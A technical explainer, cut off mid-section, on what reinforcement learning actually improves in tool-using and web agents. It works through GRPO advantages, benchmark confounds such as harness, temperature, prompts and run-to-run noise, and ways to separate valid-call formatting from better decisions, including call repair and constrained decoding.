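# What reinforcement learning improves in tool-using and web agents: valid output, error recovery or planning

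## How tool-using agents are trained and scored

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in a loop, reading an observation, taking an action and then reading the result. The action may be a web search, a click on a page, a terminal command or a query to a company's database. Since about 2024, researchers have trained such agents with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, receives a reward that depends on how the attempts turn out, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the rewarded ones. After this training, agents usually score higher, often by ten percentage points or more, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare agents.

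A higher score after training doesn't show what improved. The model may write fewer invalid commands, recover better when a command fails, stop repeating the same actions, or choose and order its actions better. Most of the open evidence on this question comes from models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and it may not apply to those systems.

### One turn of an agent

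A language model only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, runs the tools and keeps the loop going.

In an invented task, a customer has two parcels on the way, a lamp and a book, and wants the lamp sent to a new address. The agent has three tools: `find_parcel`, `check_address` and `set_address`. Each turn begins when the harness assembles a prompt from the customer's request, the record of earlier turns and a schema for each tool, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. The prompt may also include a turn count. The prompt in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes the maximum number of turns, the number used and the number left, along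 with an instruction to output exactly one action in a fixed format.

The model then writes some reasoning and a tool call such as `find_parcel(item="lamp")`, an action that names a tool and its arguments in a fixed syntax. A parser in the harness picks the call out of the text and checks it against the schema. If the call passes, the harness runs it, and the tool returns a line such as "parcel 4471, lamp, in transit". The harness adds this observation to the record, and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or uses up its turn budget, the maximum number of actions per attempt. The full record of the attempt is called its trajectory.

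An action can be invalid at three points in this sequence. It may fail to parse, break the schema (for example, by omitting or misnaming an argument), or be impossible in the current state, like redirecting a delivered parcel. Papers often use "invalid action" for any of the three.

### One round of reinforcement learning

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source framework for training agents. In each round, the model works through several separate copies of a task in parallel. The software then converts the rewards into an "advantage" for each attempt and adjusts the model's weights.

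The reward here is an outcome reward, a signal that depends only on the final result: 1 if the lamp has the right address at the end, 0 if it does not. For attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Other splits give other values:

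| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly penalizes a rare failure. Some teams leave out the division, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. In the example, this would give +0.75 and −0.25.

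The update raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. To keep the model from changing too fast, the method caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and most versions also penalize drifting away from a frozen reference model. Zhu and colleagues leave observation tokens out of the calculation because they come from the environment rather than the model.

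In the first and last rows of the table, all attempts in a group earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group adds nothing to the update, even if every attempt was wrong. A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns very little.

This is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example trajectories. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model of 3 billion parameters, to carry out tasks on websites. Out of the box it solved 6.1% of the test tasks. SFT on 9,460 recorded trajectories brought it to 20.0%, and RL after that to 33.9%. If every task were equally hard, a model with a 6.1% success rate would fail all eight attempts in about 60% of groups, and a model with a 20% success rate in about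 17%. (Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes both shares larger.)

SFT is optional: Xi and colleagues go straight to RL and report an average improvement of 33.65 points for open models such as Qwen2.5-7B. But running SFT first changes what counts as the gain from RL, because that gain is measured from the starting checkpoint, which is the model just before RL. For the 3-billion-parameter web agent, the starting checkpoint is the fine-tuned model, and SFT accounts for half of the agent's total rise of 27.8 points.

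### Why an outcome reward reinforces everything

GRPO computes one advantage per attempt and applies it to every token the model wrote in that attempt. Two of the eight parcel attempts succeeded. In one, the model found the lamp, checked the address, set it and stopped after three turns. In the other, it misspelt an argument, sent the same broken call again, corrected it, looked up the book for no reason, and finished on the ninth turn. Every token in both attempts gets +1.73, including those in the misspelt calls and the unnecessary lookup. A failed attempt may contain two correct calls before its one mistake, and those calls get −0.58.

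Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, also note that a single reward for the whole trajectory can reinforce harmful actions in successful attempts and penalise useful ones in failed attempts. The problem gets worse as attempts get longer. Zhang's survey of methods for assigning credit to single steps, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts typical agent attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites a software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong call at turn 3 makes an attempt of that length fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

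Some of this noise averages out. Over thousands of groups, training reinforces a useless lookup about as often as it discourages it, provided the lookup appears equally often in successes and failures. Training strengthens whatever tends to accompany success, including valid syntax, a well-judged retry and a good choice of parcel. Because it strengthens them all through the same number and leaves no record of how much each contributed, researchers have to find the source of a gain afterwards, by experiment. Zhang counts 56 finer-grained methods that appeared between January 2024 and July 2026, but reliable scores for single steps are hard to get outside simple environments.

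Wei and colleagues attribute the rise in success rate from 20.0% to 33.9% to RL's ability to optimise long-horizon decisions and explore new strategies. They also suspect that untrained models do badly on web tasks because they understand too little about HTML and how particular websites behave. RL may have continued to improve that understanding after SFT, and the success rates are consistent with either explanation.

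### The benchmarks

Most of the benchmarks in this field check where an attempt ended up and ignore the route, which suits an outcome reward well. The ones that matter here are these:

- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard of Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), tests tool calls. For single calls, a program parses the model's output and checks the function, the parameters and their types. The multi-turn part has 200 tasks, according to *RC-GRPO* (2026), in simulated systems such as a file system and a support desk. It is stricter than most: as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains, both the state of the system and the model's response must match a reference at every turn.
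- WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Its checkers compare the agent's answer with a reference or inspect the pages and databases it has changed.
- WebArena-Lite is a subset of 165 WebArena tasks that *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected and cleaned up, leaving out tasks that span several websites. The 3-billion-parameter web agent's scores come from it.
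- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written request.
- ALFWorld is a text version of household chores, such as finding a mug, cooling it and putting it in a cupboard.
- AppWorld has everyday errands across simulated apps for things like payments and messages, which the agent operates by writing code.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects; the agent edits the code and the projects' own tests decide.
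- Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a computer's command line.
- FrozenLake is a small grid on which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. It is simple enough for a program to calculate the exact value of every move.
- DeepCoder-MT, which Zhu and colleagues built from an existing set of programming problems, lets the agent submit a program, read the test results and revise, for up to ten turns.
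- InterCode-SQL asks the agent to answer questions by querying a database interactively.

### The candidate explanations

Suppose the parcel task has one more rule, that `set_address` works only once per parcel. Say the agent solved this task in two of eight attempts before RL and in six of eight afterwards. The failures that disappeared could have been of several kinds.

The improvement may have been in *format compliance*, which means writing actions that the harness can parse and that fit the tool's schema, whether or not they are good choices. In that case, the old model picked the right parcel and address but wrote `parcel_number` where the schema has `parcel_id`, so the harness rejected the call and the attempt ended. RL then taught the model to use the correct field name.

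Suppose `check_address` returns an error because the customer left out the postcode. The old model gives up, but the new one finds the postcode in the customer's earlier message and calls the tool again. This is *error recovery*, which means reaching the goal after a failed or mistaken action by doing something different. A *retry* is any further attempt at the same sub-goal, whether or not the agent changes its action, so an agent can retry many times without recovering.

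A *repetitive loop* is a repeated action, or a repeated cycle of actions, that brings no new information or progress. Here the old model called `find_parcel` with the same argument until its turns ran out. Every call was valid and none returned an error. The new model moved on after the first result.

The old model may also have made a bad choice and redirected the book. *Decision quality* is how good the chosen action is given the history, ignoring its syntax. *Planning* is choosing and ordering sub-goals and actions with later steps in mind. An agent that calls `set_address` before checking the address has picked the right parcel and tools, but if the check finds a mistake, the agent has already used its only change. In this case, RL taught the model to check first.

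All of these failures score zero, and all of the repairs score one. An agent that stops wasting turns on malformed calls also has more turns left to recover from real errors, so better formatting may show up as improved recovery.

Better formatting alone can raise scores substantially. Suppose any malformed call ends the attempt, and the model formats each call correctly 90% of the time. It then completes three calls without a formatting error 73% of the time, and ten calls 35% of the time. At 99% per call, those figures rise to 97% and 90%. The score on a ten-call task could therefore more than double without any change in the agent's decisions.

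### Why the source of a gain matters

A gain in valid output depends partly on the harness. A model that has learned one harness's call syntax may lose its advantage under a harness that expects a different syntax, or under one that silently corrects small errors for every model. It may also be easier to get the same gain with software that restricts the model's output to text that fits the schema.

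Better error recovery helps only when the agent has spare turns. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO on DeepCoder-MT with different turn limits, and measured pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds. With the full ten turns, the trained model scored 59.0% and the untrained model 48.3%. With a quarter of that limit, the trained model scored 29.2% and the untrained model 34.0%. The trained model could therefore be the worse choice where turns are limited or where an action can't be undone, such as a bank transfer or a deleted table. Training that reduces loops should instead help most when turns are scarce, although a harness that detects repeated calls could provide some of that gain without any training.

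Of the possible gains, better planning is the one researchers expect to transfer. An agent that has learned to check before it commits should also do so with other tools, another syntax and a smaller budget. This expectation is reasonable, but a higher score on the training benchmark is weak evidence for it, because any of the other gains would also raise the score.

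## Making the before-and-after comparison fair

Researchers have to establish that RL raised a score before asking why it did. To do this, they need to measure the starting checkpoint and the trained model under the same conditions. Many of these conditions are settings outside the model that papers often leave out, and some of them change scores by more than RL does.

### Settings outside the model

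Changing the harness alone can greatly change a model's score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, ten times per configuration. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model, solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness and 34.9% in a more elaborate one called R2E-Gym. A team that switched harnesses between its two measurements could report a change of nearly 30 points without training anything. Smaller changes within a harness, such as making its parser tolerate syntax errors, can also affect the score.

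The turn budget has to match as well, since on DeepCoder-MT it determined whether the trained model scored higher. Time limits are harder to equalize because they depend on how fast a model writes. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, the OpenThoughts-Agent paper, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note that an 8-billion-parameter model may take ten minutes for an attempt, while a 32-billion-parameter model may take an hour for the same number of turns. They therefore double the benchmark's time limits for the smaller models and multiply them by 16 for the larger ones, up to a cap of two hours. Two checkpoints of the same model write at the same speed, but the trained one may write more per attempt, so a tight limit can still affect one more than the other.

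Memory matters for similar reasons. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's specifications to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could install large packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory, and it solved tasks it could not solve before. Terminal-Bench has since used the same approach to reset the time, processor and memory limits in its version 4.0, which also drops some tasks. The before and after measurements therefore need the same version of the benchmark.

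Then there is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always takes the likeliest one. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent that Together AI and its collaborators made from Qwen3-32B with RL. These are their average scores over ten runs in R2E-Gym, the harness used to train DeepSWE-Preview:

| Temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-Preview | Apparent gain from RL |
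| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended for each model (0.6 and 1.0) | 23.9% | 34.4% | +10.5 |
| 0 for both | 22.3% | 19.2% | −3.1 |

Both differences are much larger than the noise across ten runs. In the minimal harness, the trained model still scored higher at temperature 0, with 20.4% against 16.4%. The recommended settings are arguably the fairer choice, because people would use each model with them. But the gain then reflects both the model and its sampling settings, and testing at only one temperature can't show whether the gain depends on those settings.

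### Prompts, templates and old reasoning

The most detailed study of these choices for tool calling is *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* by Liu, Qian and colleagues (ICML, 2026). They changed one part of the BFCL evaluation at a time and re-scored small open models, mostly from the Qwen family. The random seed barely affected single-turn scores, but multi-turn scores differed by up to about 3 points between seeds because a difference in an early call changes everything that follows.

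The chat template, the markup that turns a conversation into the single text the model receives, had a larger effect. In the "native" version, each earlier message keeps its own role marker (user, assistant or tool), as in the model's training. Some papers instead paste the whole history into one user message. Both versions contain the same information, but the native one scored 6 to 8 points higher on multi-turn tasks. For models that reason before they answer, keeping the reasoning from earlier turns in the prompt, rather than deleting it to save space, added another 2 to 5 points.

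The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the conversation, mattered most. Liu and colleagues added four notes to BFCL's default prompt. The notes told the model to:

1. stop once the request is fulfilled, and ask for any missing parameters
2. check each tool's required fields and types
3. break complex requests into steps
4. read error messages and retry with a corrected call

With this prompt, Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score rose from 22.7% under the default prompt to 37.2%, without any training. RL then raised it to 39.4%, a gain of 2.2 points with the same prompt before and after training. Comparing the trained model with the default-prompt score would have given a gain of 16.7 points.

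Even the 2.2 points are uncertain. The two scores are averages over three evaluation seeds, with spreads of ±1.4 and ±0.7. If those figures are standard deviations, the difference has a p-value of about 0.1, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

Liu and colleagues also checked what made the new prompt work. Repeating the default prompt twice, to match the length of the new one, gave 23.6%, so length was not the reason. The first two notes alone gave 36.0%, and all four gave 37.5%. The two full prompts also differ in call syntax. The default requires a list of Python-style calls, while the new one requires a JSON object between tags. Liu and colleagues did not test the syntax separately, so some of the 14.5-point gain may come from a format that Qwen handles better. The results therefore don't establish that the model mostly needed help with stopping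 and with valid arguments, and little with planning or recovery.

The paper calls leaderboard rankings "unreliable" without careful standardization, but it doesn't re-rank the leaderboard. On multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-4B scores well below Grok 4 (33.9%) with the default prompt and above it with the stronger one. After RL, it also passes GPT-4.1 (38.9%). However, the scores for Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 come from the official leaderboard, and neither model was tested with the stronger prompt. The results show that one model can move several places when only its own prompt improves, but not whether the order would change if every model got the same improvement.

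The trained model can also differ from one benchmark to the next. Liu and colleagues report a 12.1-point gain on a second benchmark, ACEBench, as a sign that the training transfers. That gain came from a different model, which they trained from scratch on a larger dataset. According to a footnote, their first trained model scored 66.0% on ACEBench, against 65.4% for the untrained one.

### Choosing the starting checkpoint

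The starting checkpoint matters even when the evaluation is fixed, as it did for the 3-billion-parameter web agent. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on recordings of a stronger model fixing software bugs, then ran RL on short programming problems with a pass-or-fail reward. They also tried RL without the fine-tuning, and repeated the RL stage twice with small changes. All the scores below come from the same harness, Terminus-2, with three attempts at every task. OpenThoughts-TBLite is a set of 100 command-line tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench.

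| Model | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| RL only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| SFT only | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| SFT, then RL (main run) | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 21.7 |
| SFT, then RL (exported at a different step) | 35.7 | 19.3 | 8.6 | 21.2 |
| SFT, then RL (different learning rate) | 31.3 | 15.4 | 12.4 | 19.7 |

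The main run's final model scored an average of 19.0 points higher than the raw model and 6.6 points higher than the fine-tuned one. The other 12.4 points came from SFT, so a paper that reports the full difference between its final and raw models as "the gain from RL" includes the gain from SFT. The raw score also depends partly on how familiar the model is with the harness. Qwen3-8B solves 5.3% of the 100 SWE-bench tasks in Terminus-2, but 13.7% in the harness that suits it best. A short SFT stage can teach a model a harness's conventions, and RL can teach them too if SFT hasn't already.

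How much RL adds depends on the model it starts from. The same kind of RL training added 6.6 points after SFT but only 0.9 without it, so SFT helped partly by giving RL enough successes to learn from.

A fair comparison should also consider whether more imitation data could have replaced RL. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-8B on 100,000 trajectories, ten times as many, without RL. It averaged 27.4% across seven benchmarks, against 27.9% for the two-stage model. RL clearly improved this starting checkpoint, but much more imitation data achieved nearly the same average.

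### How much identical runs differ

One source of chance in the comparison is evaluation noise, the variation from running the same model on the same tasks again. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten identical runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't help, because small numerical differences in the software that runs the model still occasionally change a token. In one example, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, then differed in a phrase, searched different places and ended with opposite results.

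The number of runs that each model needs follows from a standard formula:

*n* ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (*σ* / *δ*)² ≈ 15.7 (*σ* / *δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *δ* is the smallest gain worth detecting. The constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With the typical *σ* of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each model and a 1-point gain takes 36, but a 10-point gain takes only one. Smaller benchmarks need more runs because *σ* is larger. With 100 tasks instead of 500, *σ* is about 2.2 times as large, so the comparison needs five times as many runs.

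The other kind is training noise. Repeating the RL produces a different model, and evaluating the first model more times can't show how different. In *MLToolBench* (2026), the scores from three RL runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, all starting from the same SFT checkpoint, had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *DAGent* (2026) reports less than 1.6 points for its own method with Qwen3-8B over three training seeds. Many teams can't afford to repeat the training. The main results of *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), for example, rest on one training run per configuration.

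The last three rows of the table above are the replicate study from the OpenThoughts-Agent project. Raoof and colleagues calculate that the three runs differ by about 1.6 points on the core benchmarks and 2.0 on the held-out ones, which they had not used during development. They report a gain from RL of about 5 points on the core set, roughly three times the spread between runs on that set, and conclude that training noise is unlikely to explain it.

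That conclusion seems right, although three runs are limited evidence for it. The runs differ in the exported step or the learning rate rather than the seed, so they don't isolate the effect of chance. A standard deviation from three values is also very imprecise. For the core set it is 0.8 points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5. The stronger evidence is that all three runs beat the SFT checkpoint on all three benchmarks in the table. The gains on single benchmarks are much less stable than the average. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they are 6.8, 1.9 and 5.7 points, and a team that had trained only once could have reported any of these.

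### Testing the same tasks before and after

A comparison can be much more sensitive if it follows individual tasks. Raoof and colleagues report that on their 100 SWE-bench tasks, RL turned 18 from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. The other 81 didn't change and carry no information about which model is better. If the two models were equally good, each of the 19 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven:

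*p* = 2 × (1 + 19) / 2¹⁹ = 40 / 524,288 ≈ 0.00008

The 1 is the number of ways to get no reversals among 19 changes, and the 19 is the number of ways to get exactly one. If we instead treated the 24 successes out of 100 before training and 36 after as results on two unrelated sets of tasks, *p* would be about 0.06. Pairing removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

However, Raoof and colleagues don't define a flip. Each model attempted every task three times, so "pass" could mean at least one success, at least two, or all three. If a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, two evaluations with no training in between would show a change from fail to pass with a probability of 23% under the first rule, 17% under the second and 3% under the third.

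The test doesn't depend on which rule was used, provided it was chosen in advance and applied equally to both models. If training didn't change an agent's ability on a task, the result is as likely to flip from pass to fail as from fail to pass, so noise adds to both counts. A lopsided rule would invalidate the test, such as one that counted a single success after training as a pass but required three failures for a regression.

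It is clearer that there was a gain than how large it was. The flips imply a net gain of 17 tasks, while the average success rate on the same 100 tasks rose by 12 points. The main run was the best of eight that used different training data, and the team ranked them partly on these same tasks, which favors a run that did well on them by chance. Multiplying *p* by eight to allow for this still gives only about 0.0006. But on all 500 tasks the gain was only 5.4 points. If the 12-point and 5.4-point gains compare the same two models, the gain on the 400 tasks outside the subset was just under 4 points.

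So the improvement is real, but probably smaller than the flips suggest. The sign test can't identify its cause, because a flip looks the same whichever ability improved. The agent may also have run out of time less often. Among attempts that ended without an error or timeout, the average reward fell from 0.65 to 0.54, which Raoof and colleagues attribute to harder attempts that used to time out and now finish.

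## Measuring how much of the gain is valid output

Valid output is usually the first explanation to test, because a program can check most of it. The test needs a line between a call with a broken form and a call that is simply a bad idea, and tool calls can fail anywhere between the two. In these examples the lamp is parcel 4471 and the book is parcel 4472:

| Failure | Example | What catches it |
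| --- | --- | --- |
| Unparseable text | `set_address(parcel_id=4471` with no closing bracket | the parser |
| Unknown tool | `redirect_parcel(...)`, which doesn't exist | the schema check |
| Missing, misnamed or mistyped argument | `parcel_number=4471` | the schema check |
| Well-formed call with a wrong value | `parcel_id=4472`, the book | the final check of the task |
| Valid call at the wrong time | `set_address` before `check_address` | the final check of the task |

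The harness can detect the first three without knowing what the customer wants, so they count as format. The last two are decisions.

Some cases are harder to classify. A model that writes `redirect_parcel` may have misremembered a tool's name, or it may be attempting an action that none of its tools supports. A missing address may be an oversight, or the customer may never have given one, in which case the agent should have asked. A date written as "5 March" passes a schema that accepts any text but fails in a tool that expects "2026-03-05". Formatting errors like this are common. In *ToolRLA*, Pengbo Liu (2026) trained an agent for financial advisers and sorted 200 of its remaining failures by hand. Wrong argument values made up 39%, and most of these were badly formatted IDs and dates.

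Training methods for tool calling draw the line in different places:

- Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, count only the tags around the reasoning, the call and the reply as format. Tool and argument names belong to correctness.
- *ToolRLA* also counts valid JSON, field names and the spelling of the tool's name as format.
- *PORTool* (2025) has a "formatting" score in which 0.55 of the 1 available point depends on whether the calls execute successfully.
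- *RODS* (2026) gives a turn −3 for broken XML, −2 for a schema error and −1 for a call with valid syntax that fails when the tool runs it.

*ToolRLA* therefore counts a misspelled tool name as a format error, while *ToolRL* counts it as a correctness error. *PORTool* lowers the "formatting" score for an attempt to redirect a delivered parcel, even if the attempt is correctly formatted. Two teams could train the same model, get the same gain and disagree about how much of it came from better formatting. Reporting each row of the table separately avoids this.

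### Repairing the calls

The most direct test is to fix the broken calls of both checkpoints and see how much of the gain remains. It goes like this:

1. Write the repair rules before looking at any scores. They may close a bracket, turn the text "4471" into a number, or rename an argument when only one match is possible.
2. Run the starting checkpoint and the trained model with a strict parser, which rejects every broken call.
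3. Run both again with the repair rules switched on.

In multi-turn tasks, the repair has to happen while the agent is running. Re-scoring saved trajectories isn't enough, because a repaired call returns an observation the model never saw in the original attempt.

Suppose the four scores are these:

| | Strict parsing | With repair | Effect of repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | 20 | 32 | +12 |
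| Trained model | 45 | 47 | +2 |
| Gain from RL | 25 | 15 | 10 |

RL adds 25 points under strict parsing and 15 when invalid calls are repaired, so 10 points of the gain depend on validity. A team whose harness already repairs calls should expect a gain of 15 points from this training. RL sometimes makes a model's calls less valid, in which case repair would help the trained model more than the untrained one, and the difference between the two gains would be negative.

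The 15 points can include gains from error recovery and fewer loops as well as from better planning. The 10 points include whatever the agent achieves with the turns it saves by making valid calls.

A task may also fail for another reason after a broken call is repaired. If the starting checkpoint wrote `parcel_number=4472`, for example, repair turns this into a valid call that redirects the book, but the task still scores zero. The 12 points that repair adds to the starting checkpoint therefore count only the tasks where fixing the format was enough to succeed. Many more tasks may have contained a broken call.

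Valid syntax raises the score more when a model makes better decisions. Suppose that repair fixes every format error and that these errors affect good and bad decisions equally often. The starting checkpoint then decides well enough on 32% of tasks and formats well enough on 62.5% of those (20/32), which gives its score of 20%. The trained model decides well enough on 47% of tasks and formats well enough on 95.7% of those (45/47), which gives 45%. Improving only the formatting would raise the score from 20 to 0.32 × 95.7 = 30.6, a gain of 10.6 points. Improving the decisions first would raise it to 0.47 × 62.5 = 29.4, leaving 15.6 points for the formatting. Validity thus accounts for 10.6 to 15.6 of the 25 points, depending on which improvement we count first. I wouldn't read much into a claim that "40% of the gain was format" without both models' scores with and without repair.

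The estimate is also noisier than the gain, because it combines four scores instead of two. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and one run per configuration, its standard error is √4 × 1.5 = 3 points, so the true value behind the 10-point estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16. Matching the precision of a simple gain takes twice as many runs of each configuration.

Above all, repair must not correct a wrong choice. A rule that replaces `redirect_parcel` with `set_address`, or fills in a missing address from the customer's profile, makes a decision the agent should have made. The starting checkpoint usually makes more of these mistakes, so repair raises its score more, and an improvement in decisions is then miscounted as an improvement in format. A reasonable safeguard is to allow only rules that need the call and the schema but not the customer's request. That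 excludes asking another language model to fix the call.

Scoring can also create the opposite error, making formatting differences look like bad judgment. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) compared extracted values with the expected ones and initially found 23 content mismatches. Ten of them disappeared when the comparison ignored case, spacing and punctuation, so that "TechCorp Inc." matched "TechCorp Inc".

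Some teams parse output leniently during training. *Tool-R0* (2026) rewards a call if it parses under a "relaxed loader". This reward doesn't discourage mistakes that the loader accepts, so testing the model with a strict parser may underestimate what it learned.

### Forcing every call to be valid

Constrained decoding prevents broken calls instead of fixing them. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a call that fits the schema and sets the probability of all others to zero. After `parcel_id=`, for instance, the program might allow only digits.

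This can greatly change an untrained model's scores. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which describes software for this purpose, reports results for four Llama models on BFCL. I calculated the last column by dividing the rise in correct calls by the rise in valid ones.

| Model | Valid calls before | Correct calls before | Correct calls with constraint | Newly valid calls that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
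| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1% | 6.1% | 32.8% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% | 33.1% | 77.8% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 59.5% | 80.9% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.9% | 45.6% | 86.4% | 85% |

With the constraint, all calls were valid. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 45 points without any training, a larger gain than most RL papers report. For the smallest model, two-thirds of the newly valid calls were still wrong.

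*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested four model families on BFCL with five seeds and found much smaller effects. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised validity by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral checkpoints already produced valid calls every time, and the constraint didn't change their accuracy. The contrast with the Llama models in the table suggests that validity depends as much on the prompt and the call format as on the model. When a paper starts from a badly matched prompt, RL has many format errors to fix.

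Chavan shows which errors the constraint can't fix, using five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 small tasks. Without the constraint, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The constraint fixed this completely. Another task needed two calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without the constraint, because a single call also satisfied the schema. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under the constraint and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Fourteen tasks are too few for reliable percentages, though the examples are useful.

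Constrained decoding can distort the comparison in ways that repair doesn't. The clearest measurements come from Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*. Lee gave Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters a query and ten tools, and asked them to name the right tool or answer "None". Half of the items had no suitable tool. A constraint usually determines both which tokens the model may write and where it stops, so Lee tested three conditions with an identical prompt:

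- free text of up to 256 tokens
- free text that stops after the first line
- one line that can contain only a tool's name or "None"

For Qwen3-4B in English, correct tool choices rose by 59.6 points from the first condition to the last. The stopping rule alone produced 53.7 of those points, probably because the scoring rejects any answer that mentions two tools, and a long explanation easily does. Someone who compared only the results with and without the constraint would have attributed the whole gain to the restriction on tool names.

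The restriction also changed decisions. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model in English, adding it to the one-line limit raised correct tool choices by 26.5 points and lowered correct "None" answers by 23.5, because the model called tools more often. Across all conditions, Lee counted 698 items where the restriction turned a wrong answer into a correct "None". In 545 of them the earlier output had no readable answer, and none of the 698 earlier outputs contained a correct decision in a form the scorer rejected. So in most of these cases the restriction made the model produce a decision rather than revealing one it had already made.

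A badly chosen constraint can even stop a model from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that some models open a tool call with an XML-style tag, which they can't write if the constraint demands JSON from the first token. According to Lee, every open-weight model in that study stopped calling tools.

However, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a proof that the technique does no harm when the prompt and the expected output format stay the same. The tag problem clearly breaks the second condition. Lee's drop in "None" answers is harder to reconcile with the proof, since the prompt and the length limit were the same on both sides of the comparison, though the proof may define the expected format more narrowly. Even so, a proof of no harm would not help much in measuring what share of the gain is valid output, because a constraint that improves decisions distorts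 the comparison as much as one that worsens them.

These experiments show that repairing format can add from 0 to 45 points on BFCL. They used released models and didn't compare the same model before and after RL, so they don't show how much of that gain RL achieves.

### Asking for a different syntax

Another way to separate form from content is to keep the tasks the same and change the syntax. BFCL's fourth version includes such a format-sensitivity test, which varies how the prompt presents the tools and which syntax the call must use.

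Scores can depend heavily on the syntax a model must use for its calls. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested two diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes rather than writing it from left to right. On the part of BFCL built from real users' requests, Dream-7B scored 63.9% with calls in JSON and 22.4% with calls in Python syntax. LLaDA-8B's score dropped less, from 59.6% to 50.3%. The paper concludes that the models can choose the right function but often fail to write the call correctly. That is a natural explanation, but a less familiar syntax could also make a model worse at choosing values.

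Neither model is typical of the agents that researchers train with RL. But the result makes it more plausible that part of Qwen3-4B's 14.5-point improvement under the stronger BFCL prompt came from its switch from Python-style calls to JSON. Running the format-sensitivity test on checkpoints from before and after RL would take little compute, since it needs no extra training.

### What reward ablations can tell us

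An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Several papers on tool calling ablate the reward, but their results don't necessarily show how much each skill contributes to the gain.

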